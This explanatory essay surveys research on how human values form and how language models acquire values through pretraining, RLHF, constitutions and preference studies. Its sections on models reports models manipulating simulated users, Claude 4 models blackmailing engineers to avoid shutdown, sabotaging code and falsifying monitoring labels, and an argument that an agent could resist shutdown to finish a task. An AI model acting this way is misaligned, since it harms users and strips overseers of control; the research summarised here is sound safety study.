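Bob's original self wants no videos, but if the AI shows him videos on both days, his final self is delighted. If the AI scores each day by how Bob feels that day, showing the videos and not showing them both total 0. A third day of videos would raise the total for showing them to +100, so the AI would turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

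Carroll and colleagues compare the daily method to recommender systems that learn from clicks. They compare the final method to RLHF, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore gain by flattering or misleading the raters. In a later 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else.

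Always following the original self can serve a person badly. If Bob had already been a believer when the AI met him, the AI would keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that followed his original wish would encourage him to write poems and keep him writing, however miserable he was.

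Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One judges the AI by the values a person would have developed without it. This prevents the AI from holding her to her old wishes, but the objective ignores any improvement in her values that the AI helped her make. Another considers only the next step, which can favour clickbait that people enjoy now and regret later. CEV chooses one set of values as the right one, but even this approach can lead an AI to change a person in ways that conflict with those values, as in Derek's case.

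The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. For Bob, that rules out all the videos. It would also rule out a lot of help, because some version of a person can object to almost anything.

We can't tell from the numbers which of Bob's selves is right. His table would look the same if the AI were taking him running, and he hated it on the first day and loved it from the second. Most people would object to the videos but not the running, because they think only the videos mislead him. How a value came about matters a great deal here, even though it didn't settle the debunking argument. An AI that knew how people's values usually change could at least notice when it was causing a change that would not otherwise have happened.

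### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

Whole societies change their values too. If people in 1700 had built an AI that permanently followed their values, it might still be defending slavery. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry in *ProgressGym* that today's AI systems could preserve present mistakes by learning people's values and repeating them back to millions of users.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st. The models stand in for people of their time. The researchers measured each one's values on 19 scales using 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They then set three tasks for an AI that learns from these stand-ins:

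- Follow the values of each century as they change.
- Predict the values of later centuries.
- Interact with the stand-ins, which also learn from the AI, without holding them back from the changes that really happened.

Qiu and colleagues compared AIs retrained on each century's preferences with AIs that also projected the trend forward. They trained the AIs with either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

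Projecting the trend did not reliably help. On the prediction task with DPO, the best AI that only kept up scored 31.7, compared with 31.3 for the best one that projected forward. With RLHF, projection raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. On the third task, projecting two centuries ahead gave the best result with DPO, 39.0 compared with 36.7, but with RLHF the projecting AIs stopped following instructions and could not finish the task. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

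The stand-ins are also doubtful, because nearly all the texts are in English, most people in the 13th century could not write, and the researchers found that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. More seriously, the second and third tasks reward an AI for resembling later centuries. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but an AI could score well by predicting a change for the worse.

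Qiu and three other researchers followed this up in 2025 with *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which looked for the feedback loop in records of conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in these conversations fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. This would be expected if people and models were reinforcing each other's views, but a new version might also have attracted different users or changed how people used it.

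### Four practical options

Developers could have an AI follow people's current values. A woman who asks for cake would get it, and the AI wouldn't tell her what a wiser version of herself would eat. This approach is most attractive if values depend heavily on chance or personal history, because there may then be no deeper preference to discover. If the AI can change people's values, the approach is least attractive, because the AI could make people easier to please.

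An AI could instead follow a person's reflective values, the ones she would hold after learning and thinking more. The case for this is stronger if people mostly share the same evolved emotions and reason in similar ways, because they should then reach similar conclusions. It also appeals to people who think old instincts fit modern life badly. A cautious version would go only a little beyond her current values and show her the reasoning so that she could reject it. Dearnaley suggests something similar for cravings such as the one for sugar.

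A third possibility is to rely on shared values, such as the belief that pain and human extinction are bad. The evolutionary account supports this most directly, but the developmental account supports it too where children everywhere learn the same lesson. Shared values would work well as limits on what an AI may do, but an AI could not use them to decide how to divide a city's budget between parks and concert halls.

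If culture and luck produce differences in values that reflection won't remove, a fair way of making decisions may be more useful than another search for agreement. People could vote or bargain over which values an AI should follow, and revise the result as they changed their minds. They would still need rules about who takes part and how much each person's wishes count, and people disagree about those rules partly because their values differ.

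The best option may depend on what the AI can do. Dale and Saad suggest that a personal assistant that affects only its user could reasonably follow that user's preferences, while a system that could determine the future of humanity should not depend on any one person's whims. The woman's assistant can follow her preferences alone when it orders her cake, but if it also screens job applicants for her, the family next door has a stake in which of her values it follows.

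## Which human values do language models acquire from text and feedback?

A chatbot will tell anyone who asks that someone should immediately stop a toddler who is walking towards a busy road. The chatbot has no ancestors who raised children, and it has never spent time with a child. It learned to give this answer from text written by people with such ancestors and experiences, and from the feedback of people who approved of similar answers.

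Companies train language models in stages. Each stage copies some results of human value formation and leaves out most of the causes.

### Predicting text and imitating examples

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in billions of documents. Given Heylighen's example, "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with "evil" or "morally wrong", because authors mostly write what their readers will find acceptable.

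A language model copies the judgments, arguments, excuses and stories that people wrote down, but not what made them care. A novel can describe a mother's panic as her son runs into the road, and the model will learn which words tend to follow, but it has no heart that races and no innate reward for a child's safety.

The people who write training text are also unrepresentative of humanity. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that users of Reddit, one source of that text, are very unlike the general population. And to predict text well, a model must be able to produce what a bully, a swindler or a murderous robot would say next. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a proposal that pretraining gives a model a wide repertoire of characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of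 them, the helpful assistant. This fits a 2024 finding by Rozen and colleagues, summarized by Li, that models' answers had the structure psychologists find in human values only when the researchers described a person for the model to play.

Engineers next train the model to imitate example conversations that people or other models have written. These examples show one group's idea of a good answer, including how polite it should be, but they often don't explain why the writers rejected other answers. If an example shows the assistant declining to help a man read the messages on his wife's phone, the model might learn that privacy matters, or only that it should decline questions about phones.

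### Fitting a reward to people's choices

In RLHF, engineers usually fit the reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-choice model with its rationality parameter set to 1:

chance of choosing A over B = *e*^(reward of A) ÷ [*e*^(reward of A) + *e*^(reward of B)]

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his elderly father into a care home. Answer A stresses his duty to his father, and answer B stresses his own health. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, a reward model fits their choices best when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.41.

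Perhaps all the raters were unsure and each would choose A six times out of ten, or perhaps 60 of them firmly believe in duty to parents and the other 40 firmly believe the man should look after himself. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. Either answer will do if everyone is unsure, but if the raters firmly disagree, 40% of them will think A is bad advice.

The next step, training the language model on these rewards, can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Engineers add a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour, a set-up that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats as standard. In theory, the model does best under this training by multiplying its odds of writing A instead of B by *e*^(reward gap ÷ penalty strength). If the model used to write both equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the model will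 write A 98% of the time.

Asking raters the same question twice would help distinguish the two cases. If everyone is unsure, a rater's two answers will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of the time. If raters firmly disagree with each other, each rater's answer will hardly ever change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses raters' inconsistency in a similar way, to check whether their choices reflect real preferences. Repeating questions still doesn't reveal everything about how a population's preferences differ. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues showed that this would require raters to rank at least three answers instead of comparing two.

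Training on human feedback teaches a model which responses people approve of, but not why. A rater might choose one response because it fits what her parents taught her, because she nursed her own father, or because it was late and that response came first.

### What does the averaging amount to?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it are well off, so they prefer other advice to information about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college.

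Suppose 80% of the students are richer and 20% are poorer. The grant information is worth 10 to each poorer student and nothing to the richer ones, while a tip about essays is worth 1 to each richer student and nothing to the poorer ones. On average, the information is worth 2 per student and the tip 0.8. But a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. The tip therefore wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model will score it higher.

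With more than two answers, the majority can also lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose the man with the elderly father could also get an answer C. Sixty raters rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

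| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the sixty pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

How far this applies to a real system depends partly on how the company collects its data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow the majority's preference on each pair if one person judges each comparison.

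Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two aims even though the data didn't label which was which. When they penalized answers with uncertain scores, the model was also much less likely to favor answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

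Another remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tested this with comparisons simulated from ratings and measured how much the worst-off group lost on a scale where 1 means no loss. For coffee ratings, the score was 1.227 when all groups shared one reward and 1.093 when each had its own. For ratings of text completions, the scores were 1.318 and 1.059, respectively.

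*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles that raters can have, and engineers need to know which one applies before they can decide how to treat disagreement. If raters stand in for the designers, a rater who disagrees with the company has made a mistake. If they supply evidence, for instance about whether medical advice is safe, the company should prefer the raters who are most often right. If they speak for the public, the company also needs to record a minority's disagreement.

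### Training on principles and reasons

Companies also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and an AI then gives feedback based on the same list. This training passes on conclusions that people have already debated and written down, but not the arguments and experiences behind them unless the list includes those too.

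Recent documents include more of the arguments for the values they describe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, instead describe the character they want Claude to have. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic predicts that explaining the reasons will make good values more likely to develop in training.

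OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The company says a core reason for having it is that more people should be able to use, understand and help shape AI.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on whether reasons help. In earlier fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. The researchers generated similar temptations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted them. Its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

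When the assistant in the transcripts also talked about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, so the explanations probably caused the drop. But the prompts that drew out the explanations might also have improved the answers in other ways.

In a third set of transcripts, which looked much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best imitation temptations, and both brought the rate down to about 1%. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the advice rather than the change of format.

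Kutasov and colleagues also tried to add to what the model had learned in pretraining by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still high. In their experiments, improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning. They warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it.

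### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property. They checked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in under 1%.

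Some of the consistent preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models also made more similar choices, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because the models learned from much the same text.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but let it answer that it had no preference. It gave that answer for every pair.

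Both results can be right. A person who thinks all lives count equally might still lean the same way each time if forced to choose. Forced choices can therefore reveal a consistent leaning, but they don't show that it would affect the model's decision when it could treat people equally. The neutral answer isn't conclusive either, because feedback may have taught GPT-4o only to say that lives are equal.

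Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the options or whether the model answered in numbers or words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. The models were poor at answering as people from a particular country would. Even with prompts the researchers had optimized for this, the models' answers were nearly twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

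Trhlik and colleagues had five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between outcomes either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected over 1.2 million choices. The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes based on Mazeika and colleagues' list hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied between contexts, and for a typical pair the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

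Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. With no context, or when writing a news article or Reddit post, it did so for none of them. The results don't show whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the reader expected. Either way, a safety test in one context is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

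### Values in conversations

Most people's questions to a chatbot are very different from forced choices about deaths. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use of Claude. They sampled 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment and not just facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each. The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a response.

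"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 values that Claude expressed in conversations with users. The most common were helpfulness (in 23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Claude supported the user's values in 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5%, mostly when users wanted something harmful or unethical. When it was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. This could be tact or flattery, and the study's data can't distinguish between them.

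Human reviewers agreed with nearly 99% of the labels they checked. Still, Claude was labelling its own conversations, and a model that has learned to be helpful may identify helpfulness too readily. The list also reflects Claude's job. A human assistant might seem just as professional at work but care mostly about her children.

Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, looked at one conflict more closely. If a friend bakes an awful cake, people who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something like "it's not amazing". A model from psychology explains such remarks as a weighted sum:

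total = *w*₁ × information + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × how the speaker comes across

Researchers can use the remarks a speaker chooses to estimate how much weight the speaker gives to different goals, such as being informative. Murthy and Qian's team did this for language models. They found that models that reason before answering put more weight on information. When the prompt asked for an assistant that makes people feel good, the models' weights shifted much more than people's do when given the same instruction.

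The team also trained two base models on two sets of feedback with two training methods, and tracked the weights throughout. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback or method. So feedback seems to adjust a model's existing values more than it replaces them, at least in these fairly small models.

### Acquired preferences without a drive to survive

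Heylighen thinks language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. A living thing has to keep rebuilding its body or it dies, and natural selection gave it drives to do so. A model doesn't have to maintain itself. Data centre staff keep the electricity on, and if the power fails, the program just stops. Companies select models for being useful, which favours flattery over domination. Heylighen concludes that a model has no reason of its own to want to survive or to control people.

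The unstable measurements partly support this. Hunger and fear of death change with circumstances, but they don't depend on what kind of text a person is writing, so it would be strange for a survival drive to appear in school essays but not in news articles.

But an AI could resist shutdown without any such drive. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some subgoals help with almost any goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a report by Friday, and an engineer plans to switch it off on Thursday. If the agent is pursuing the report and notices that the shutdown would prevent it from finishing, it has a reason to stop the engineer, even if it doesn't fear death.

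Heylighen replies first that nothing can pursue a single goal by working out every obstacle and every response to it, since even chess allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. Intelligence therefore needs many values to pick out what is relevant, and a model acquires these from human text. Second, Heylighen argues that a model chooses steps that seem plausible in context. It would never suggest using human flesh to maximize paperclip production, because hardly anything people have written makes that a plausible next step.

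Ordinary planning is enough here, even though the argument about chess rules out perfect planning. A chess player can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either, but she can see she is about to lose her queen. Noticing that a shutdown would stop the report takes even less foresight.

The argument from plausibility has a larger gap, because harmful steps can be plausible too. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. The model misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Heylighen allows one possible exception to the paperclip argument, for a model that has read commentaries on the paperclip story. The blackmail results suggest that this exception matters a great deal.

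If Kutasov and colleagues are right, then Heylighen is right that the models made the threat because they were playing a part they had learned from human writing, not because they had a survival instinct. The engineer would receive the same threat in either case.

Fairly narrow training can change how a model behaves without removing what it knows. This counts against Heylighen's other claim, that knowledge and values can't be separated in language models because they learn both from the same text. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports signs that training a model to exploit loopholes in its reward worsens its behaviour more generally. Anthropic's alignment blog lists case studies from 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI.

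Heylighen expects some harm from models that are trying to help, such as one that might blackmail a user's boss to save the user's job. Heylighen proposes better guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse. This can work for the cases the training covers. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the blackmail test, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those temptations.

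## Does human value formation show how to train an AI?

Parents praise and scold a child for some years in one home and can't rehearse every temptation with her, yet most children grow into adults who wouldn't rob a stranger if they had the chance. AI developers would like training to work that well, so some researchers have looked for a method in how humans form values. They disagree about which part of that process to learn from. An adult's values come from natural selection over millions of years and from learning within one lifetime, and the two suggest different things about AI.

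### Is training an AI like evolution?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a network trained to score well on some measure could come to pursue a different goal that happened to go along with high scores. Their example from nature was human evolution, in which natural selection favoured inclusive fitness but produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky later called human evolution the only case we know about. If the comparison holds, an AI trained to be helpful could end up caring about something else, and its engineers might discover this only once it had the power to act on it.

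Pope replied in 2022 that learning within a lifetime is a much closer match to AI training than evolution is. Evolution adjusted only genes. The genes built brains with reward circuits, and the brains then learned what to value. Engineers adjust a network's connections directly, much as a brain adjusts its own. Pope also thinks human lives provide more evidence, because our species evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up with slightly different genes and surroundings.

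Evolution also had no real chance of making people value inclusive fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. Reward can strengthen only thoughts that people have, and selection can favour a value only if some people are born more inclined to hold it than others. A language model, by contrast, learns a concept of honesty from its pretraining text before anyone trains it to be honest.

Pope guessed how much weight to give each source of evidence when predicting an AI's values: about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution, and 36% to everything else, including economics and experiments on AI. Pope said these figures were not deeply considered, and later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI.

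In a later essay, Pope used the same distinction against a forecast that AI will suddenly leap ahead in ability while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who make this forecast often point to the human leap from stone tools to spacecraft. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. It makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all that learning died with the animal. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000, knowledge builds up more than 100,000 times faster than it could through genes. Engineers don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so Pope sees no reason to expect a leap of that kind. (Pope does think AI could advance very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research.)

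For a similar reason, contraception is weaker evidence than it seems. A man who uses it today learned his values in a modern city, not on the savannah, so his behaviour reveals little about what happens when a mind that has finished training meets a new situation.

These arguments make evolution a poor guide to how far an AI's values will stray, but they don't remove the original worry. Most people don't simply pursue reward, just as the dog owner would refuse a wire that constantly rewarded her brain. Pope accepts this, and calls it a misalignment between people and their own reward circuits. Engineers who train an AI with reward should therefore expect it to value something other than reward. Pope claims, more hopefully, that a learner's experience makes its values fairly predictable. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to wipe them out if she becomes very powerful.

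### Would a second run produce the same values?

Billions of human lives provide far fewer than billions of independent tests, because nearly all those people had similar innate drives and were raised by other humans. Their lives show what happens when the reward function varies a little, whereas a programmer can give an AI almost any reward function. Pope concedes that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds, but points out that the evolution of one species is an even smaller sample.

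One reader thought that pointing to the process that made human values proves little. In the reader's analogy, a gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, but the second is unlikely to hit the first. A similar process in another kind of creature might produce ones that care about each other and, with luck, keep humans as pets.

Turner answered that engineers would try to reproduce only the part of human learning that matters, not rerun evolution, and that small errors need not be disastrous. He imagined a version of a person whose brain had rewarded her for scuttling spiders instead of small fluffy animals. The two versions could still get along, perhaps by setting aside part of the galaxy for rabbits and part for spiders.

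That seems plausible for those two, because they share everything else, including sympathy and a willingness to bargain. An AI without sympathy would have much less reason to leave anyone their rabbits, so the example makes it more important to know which rewards lead people to care about each other.

### Miller's comparison with genes and brains

Miller reads the history of evolution as a partial success. He compares the relationship between genes and an animal's brain to the one humans will have with a superintelligent AI. Genes are slow and can't perceive anything, but they build the circuits that determine what the brain finds rewarding. As a result, most animals behave in ways that spread their genes.

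He illustrates the difficulty with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their creatures lived among carnivores, food and obstacles, and each had one network that chose its actions and another that scored how well things were going. Genes fixed the scoring network for life, and the creature learned to do whatever that network scored highly. In the first generations, most of the scoring networks were bad, and learning made the creatures behave worse. A creature that found carnivores attractive got better at running towards them. Once selection had produced good scoring networks, the creatures quickly learned to behave sensibly.

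Miller points out that animals have many separate drives, such as feeding, mating and avoiding parasites, and no master goal that covers them all. An animal can't choose a mate by waiting to count its grandchildren, so it needs specific preferences by the time it is mature. He concludes that engineers should expect to need different solutions for a robot that looks after children and an AI that shares electricity with humans. He also warns that evolution took 540 million years and quadrillions of failures to get this far.

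Byrnes objected that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether or not an engineer would find it hard, so we can't infer the difficulty from the number of failures. He's right, but an engineer who didn't know which rewards lead to which values would also have to rely on trial and error, and could tolerate far fewer failures.

Hubinger and colleagues judge evolution by whether people aim at fitness, and people do not. Miller judges it by whether animals' behavior promotes fitness, and it mostly does in conditions like those their ancestors lived in. An AI that passed only Miller's test might be safe until its circumstances changed.

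### The reward that Byrnes thinks AI lacks

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, expects future AI to be ruthless by default and asks why most people aren't. His answer is mainly Approval Reward, the proposed drive that makes a friend's approval pleasant even when a person only imagines it.

This reward is unusual because it responds to the person's own thoughts. Nearly all reward functions in AI research respond to something outside the learner's head, such as points in a game. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. Byrnes predicts that the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following the rules, rather than become proud of following them. It would have no reason to follow them when no one was watching.

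A reward that responds to thoughts can also make people want to have different desires. An ordinary goal-seeking AI that wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that goal, because the cancer might otherwise go uncured, so it would resist anyone who tried to change it. People, however, often welcome a change in their values if they think their friends would admire it. Byrnes uses the same reward to explain long-term plans. An 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor has never been rewarded for being one, but she can feel proud today of signing up for a chemistry class.

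Whether an AI will have a drive like Approval Reward depends on how people build it. An AI that learns by reinforcement will lack the drive unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. A language model imitates people who have the drive, so to some extent it behaves as if it had the drive too. Pessimists expect this imitation to break down as models become more capable, and optimists find the pessimists' reasons hard to follow. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with fully human abilities.

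That leaves open whether pride a model learned by imitation would hold up in new situations, which is the question that matters most for the systems people use now. Anthropic's blackmail experiments offer a little support to both sides, since some kinds of training carried over to new situations much better than others. Whether imitated pride holds up may therefore depend on how the model learned it.

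### Two routes to pride in honesty

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers how to give an AI these drives on purpose. He imagines that someone has worked out how to build an AI that learns as a brain does, and that this person asks him what reward function to use.

He would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out their hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. In the simplified formula for his social circuit, reward = *s* × *f* × *p*, this means keeping *f*, the rating from enemy to friend, above zero for everyone. But if people understand each other's feelings by briefly reproducing them, an AI with no spite might misread spiteful people.

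Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. Byrnes describes two ways a learner can come to take pride in something.

On the "person-first" route, the learner admires someone and adopts that person's standards. Engineers would have more control over this than parents of teenagers do, because they could choose whom the AI admires by using software that recognizes that person on video. But they couldn't choose what the AI learned from the person's approval. If they picked a man called Hugh, he might approve of an honest answer one day and a flattering one the next. The approved answers would have only Hugh's approval in common, so the AI would probably learn to impress him. Byrnes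 also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how an answer comes across.

The "desire-first" route starts from something the learner enjoys for its own sake. For example, a man who loves wine is excited to hear somebody talk about it well, and comes to admire the speaker. He wants people like that to admire him too, so he becomes proud of knowing about wine. To get honesty this way, Byrnes would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It might then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty the same way, and he prefers this route for AI.

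The weak point is the step from enjoying the truth to telling it. A spy may love working out the truth and still lie as part of the job. Byrnes suggests that thoughts about one's own interests somehow spill over into thoughts about other people, which makes sharing a discovery feel good. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that others share one's interests, which a clever AI would soon correct. He now leans towards an explanation that involves no mistake, but is still quite uncertain.

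### Would pride survive a great difference in power?

Byrnes argues both sides of this question in a dialogue with himself. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught. An AI much more intelligent than people could think of lies that nobody could detect, so the thought of getting caught would not deter it. If it wanted admiration, it might alter people's brains to make them adore it. People with unchecked power over others also tend to behave badly.

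He replies that pride doesn't always depend on consequences. Some people care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and hardly anyone tries to manipulate a cartoon character into liking them. He also notices that he worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is happy to annoy people with an opinion he is sure of. He concludes that he is protecting his idea of himself more than his reputation. He thinks this kind of pride can survive an extreme difference in power, but only if the learner acquires it in the right way.

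The evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of one man's observations of himself, plus the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's opinion stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. Unlike Lee, a superintelligent AI might not need people's cooperation.

A reader of the 2025 essay described a different way for pride to fail. They had deliberately replaced the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character of their choosing. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, and since then the deaths of people they loved had hardly affected them. This is only one person's account, but an AI that could choose its own imaginary judge might be able to approve of anything. Byrnes told another reader that he had strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an AI.

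The two drives could also conflict. An AI that wanted people to feel pleasure and wanted to follow their norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted the heroin. Byrnes answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and could disapprove. He adds that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should influence the AI without dominating it. He doesn't know what that strength is, and he accepts that the argument isn't airtight.

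### What Byrnes has not worked out

The AI would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could find. Byrnes leans towards letting it learn these concepts by watching videos of people. Engineers would then search the network for the concepts and label them. He says nobody has a detailed enough model of human emotions to guide the search. He also doesn't know whether the desire-first route would work in an AI without human-like emotions.

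Engineers must also decide when to stop correcting the AI. Suppose they teach it what counts as harming someone, and it later invents a way to copy minds into computers. If they keep training it on people's reactions, those reactions may be unreliable because the technology is so unfamiliar. If they stop, what it learned about harm may no longer fit a world with that technology. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but mostly favours continuing.

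He would use the first such AI as an adviser that works out the dangers of still more powerful AI and tells people about them, even if they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail, but he prefers it because he thinks the others are worse.

Some writers doubt that engineers need to build in these drives. According to *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, people constantly simulate what others want, and doing what others want often feels good in itself, even with strangers. If the simulation produces the good feeling, an AI that gets better at simulating people may become kinder as a by-product. But a swindler also needs to simulate what his victim wants. Byrnes's theory explains the difference between a swindler and a friend by their rewards, and the hypothesis would need its own explanation.

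*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets a lower standard. An AI's motives could be quite unlike ours, provided they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Engineers would then not have to copy a brain circuit that nobody fully understands. They would still need to know how the AI would behave if it had a real chance to seize power, which they can't safely test by giving it one. The essay acknowledges that its answer gives no extra reassurance about an AI that only pretends to share its trainers' aims.

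### Learning generosity from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI should pick up the values of the community it works in, as a child does. Andrew Meltzoff, co-director of I-LABS, which took part in the study, is quoted in the institute's article *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* as saying that children's values are more "caught" than "taught".

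Three hundred American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The player's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook had to walk much further for hers. The player could put an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens to help her, but this took time and lowered the player's score. Players thought the other cook was a person, though a computer controlled her.

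In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21, were much larger than the difference between the averages, so a player's group was a poor predictor of their generosity.

Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group. The function for Latino players gave more reward when an onion was on the bridge or the other cook was holding one. An AI that followed it valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than an AI that followed the function for White players. This difference persisted in six new kitchens without further training.

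The last test replaced the cooking game with a choice about money. An AI with 5 units of money could keep its savings or give 1 unit at a time to a poorer neighbour, who started with 2. Both had regular expenses, and the AI earned more. Over 100 runs of 100 steps each, the AI with the Latino players' reward function donated more often. But the researchers had specified by hand that another cook holding an onion was like a neighbour holding money. They had therefore done the hardest part of the generalization themselves, and they say future systems should learn such links.
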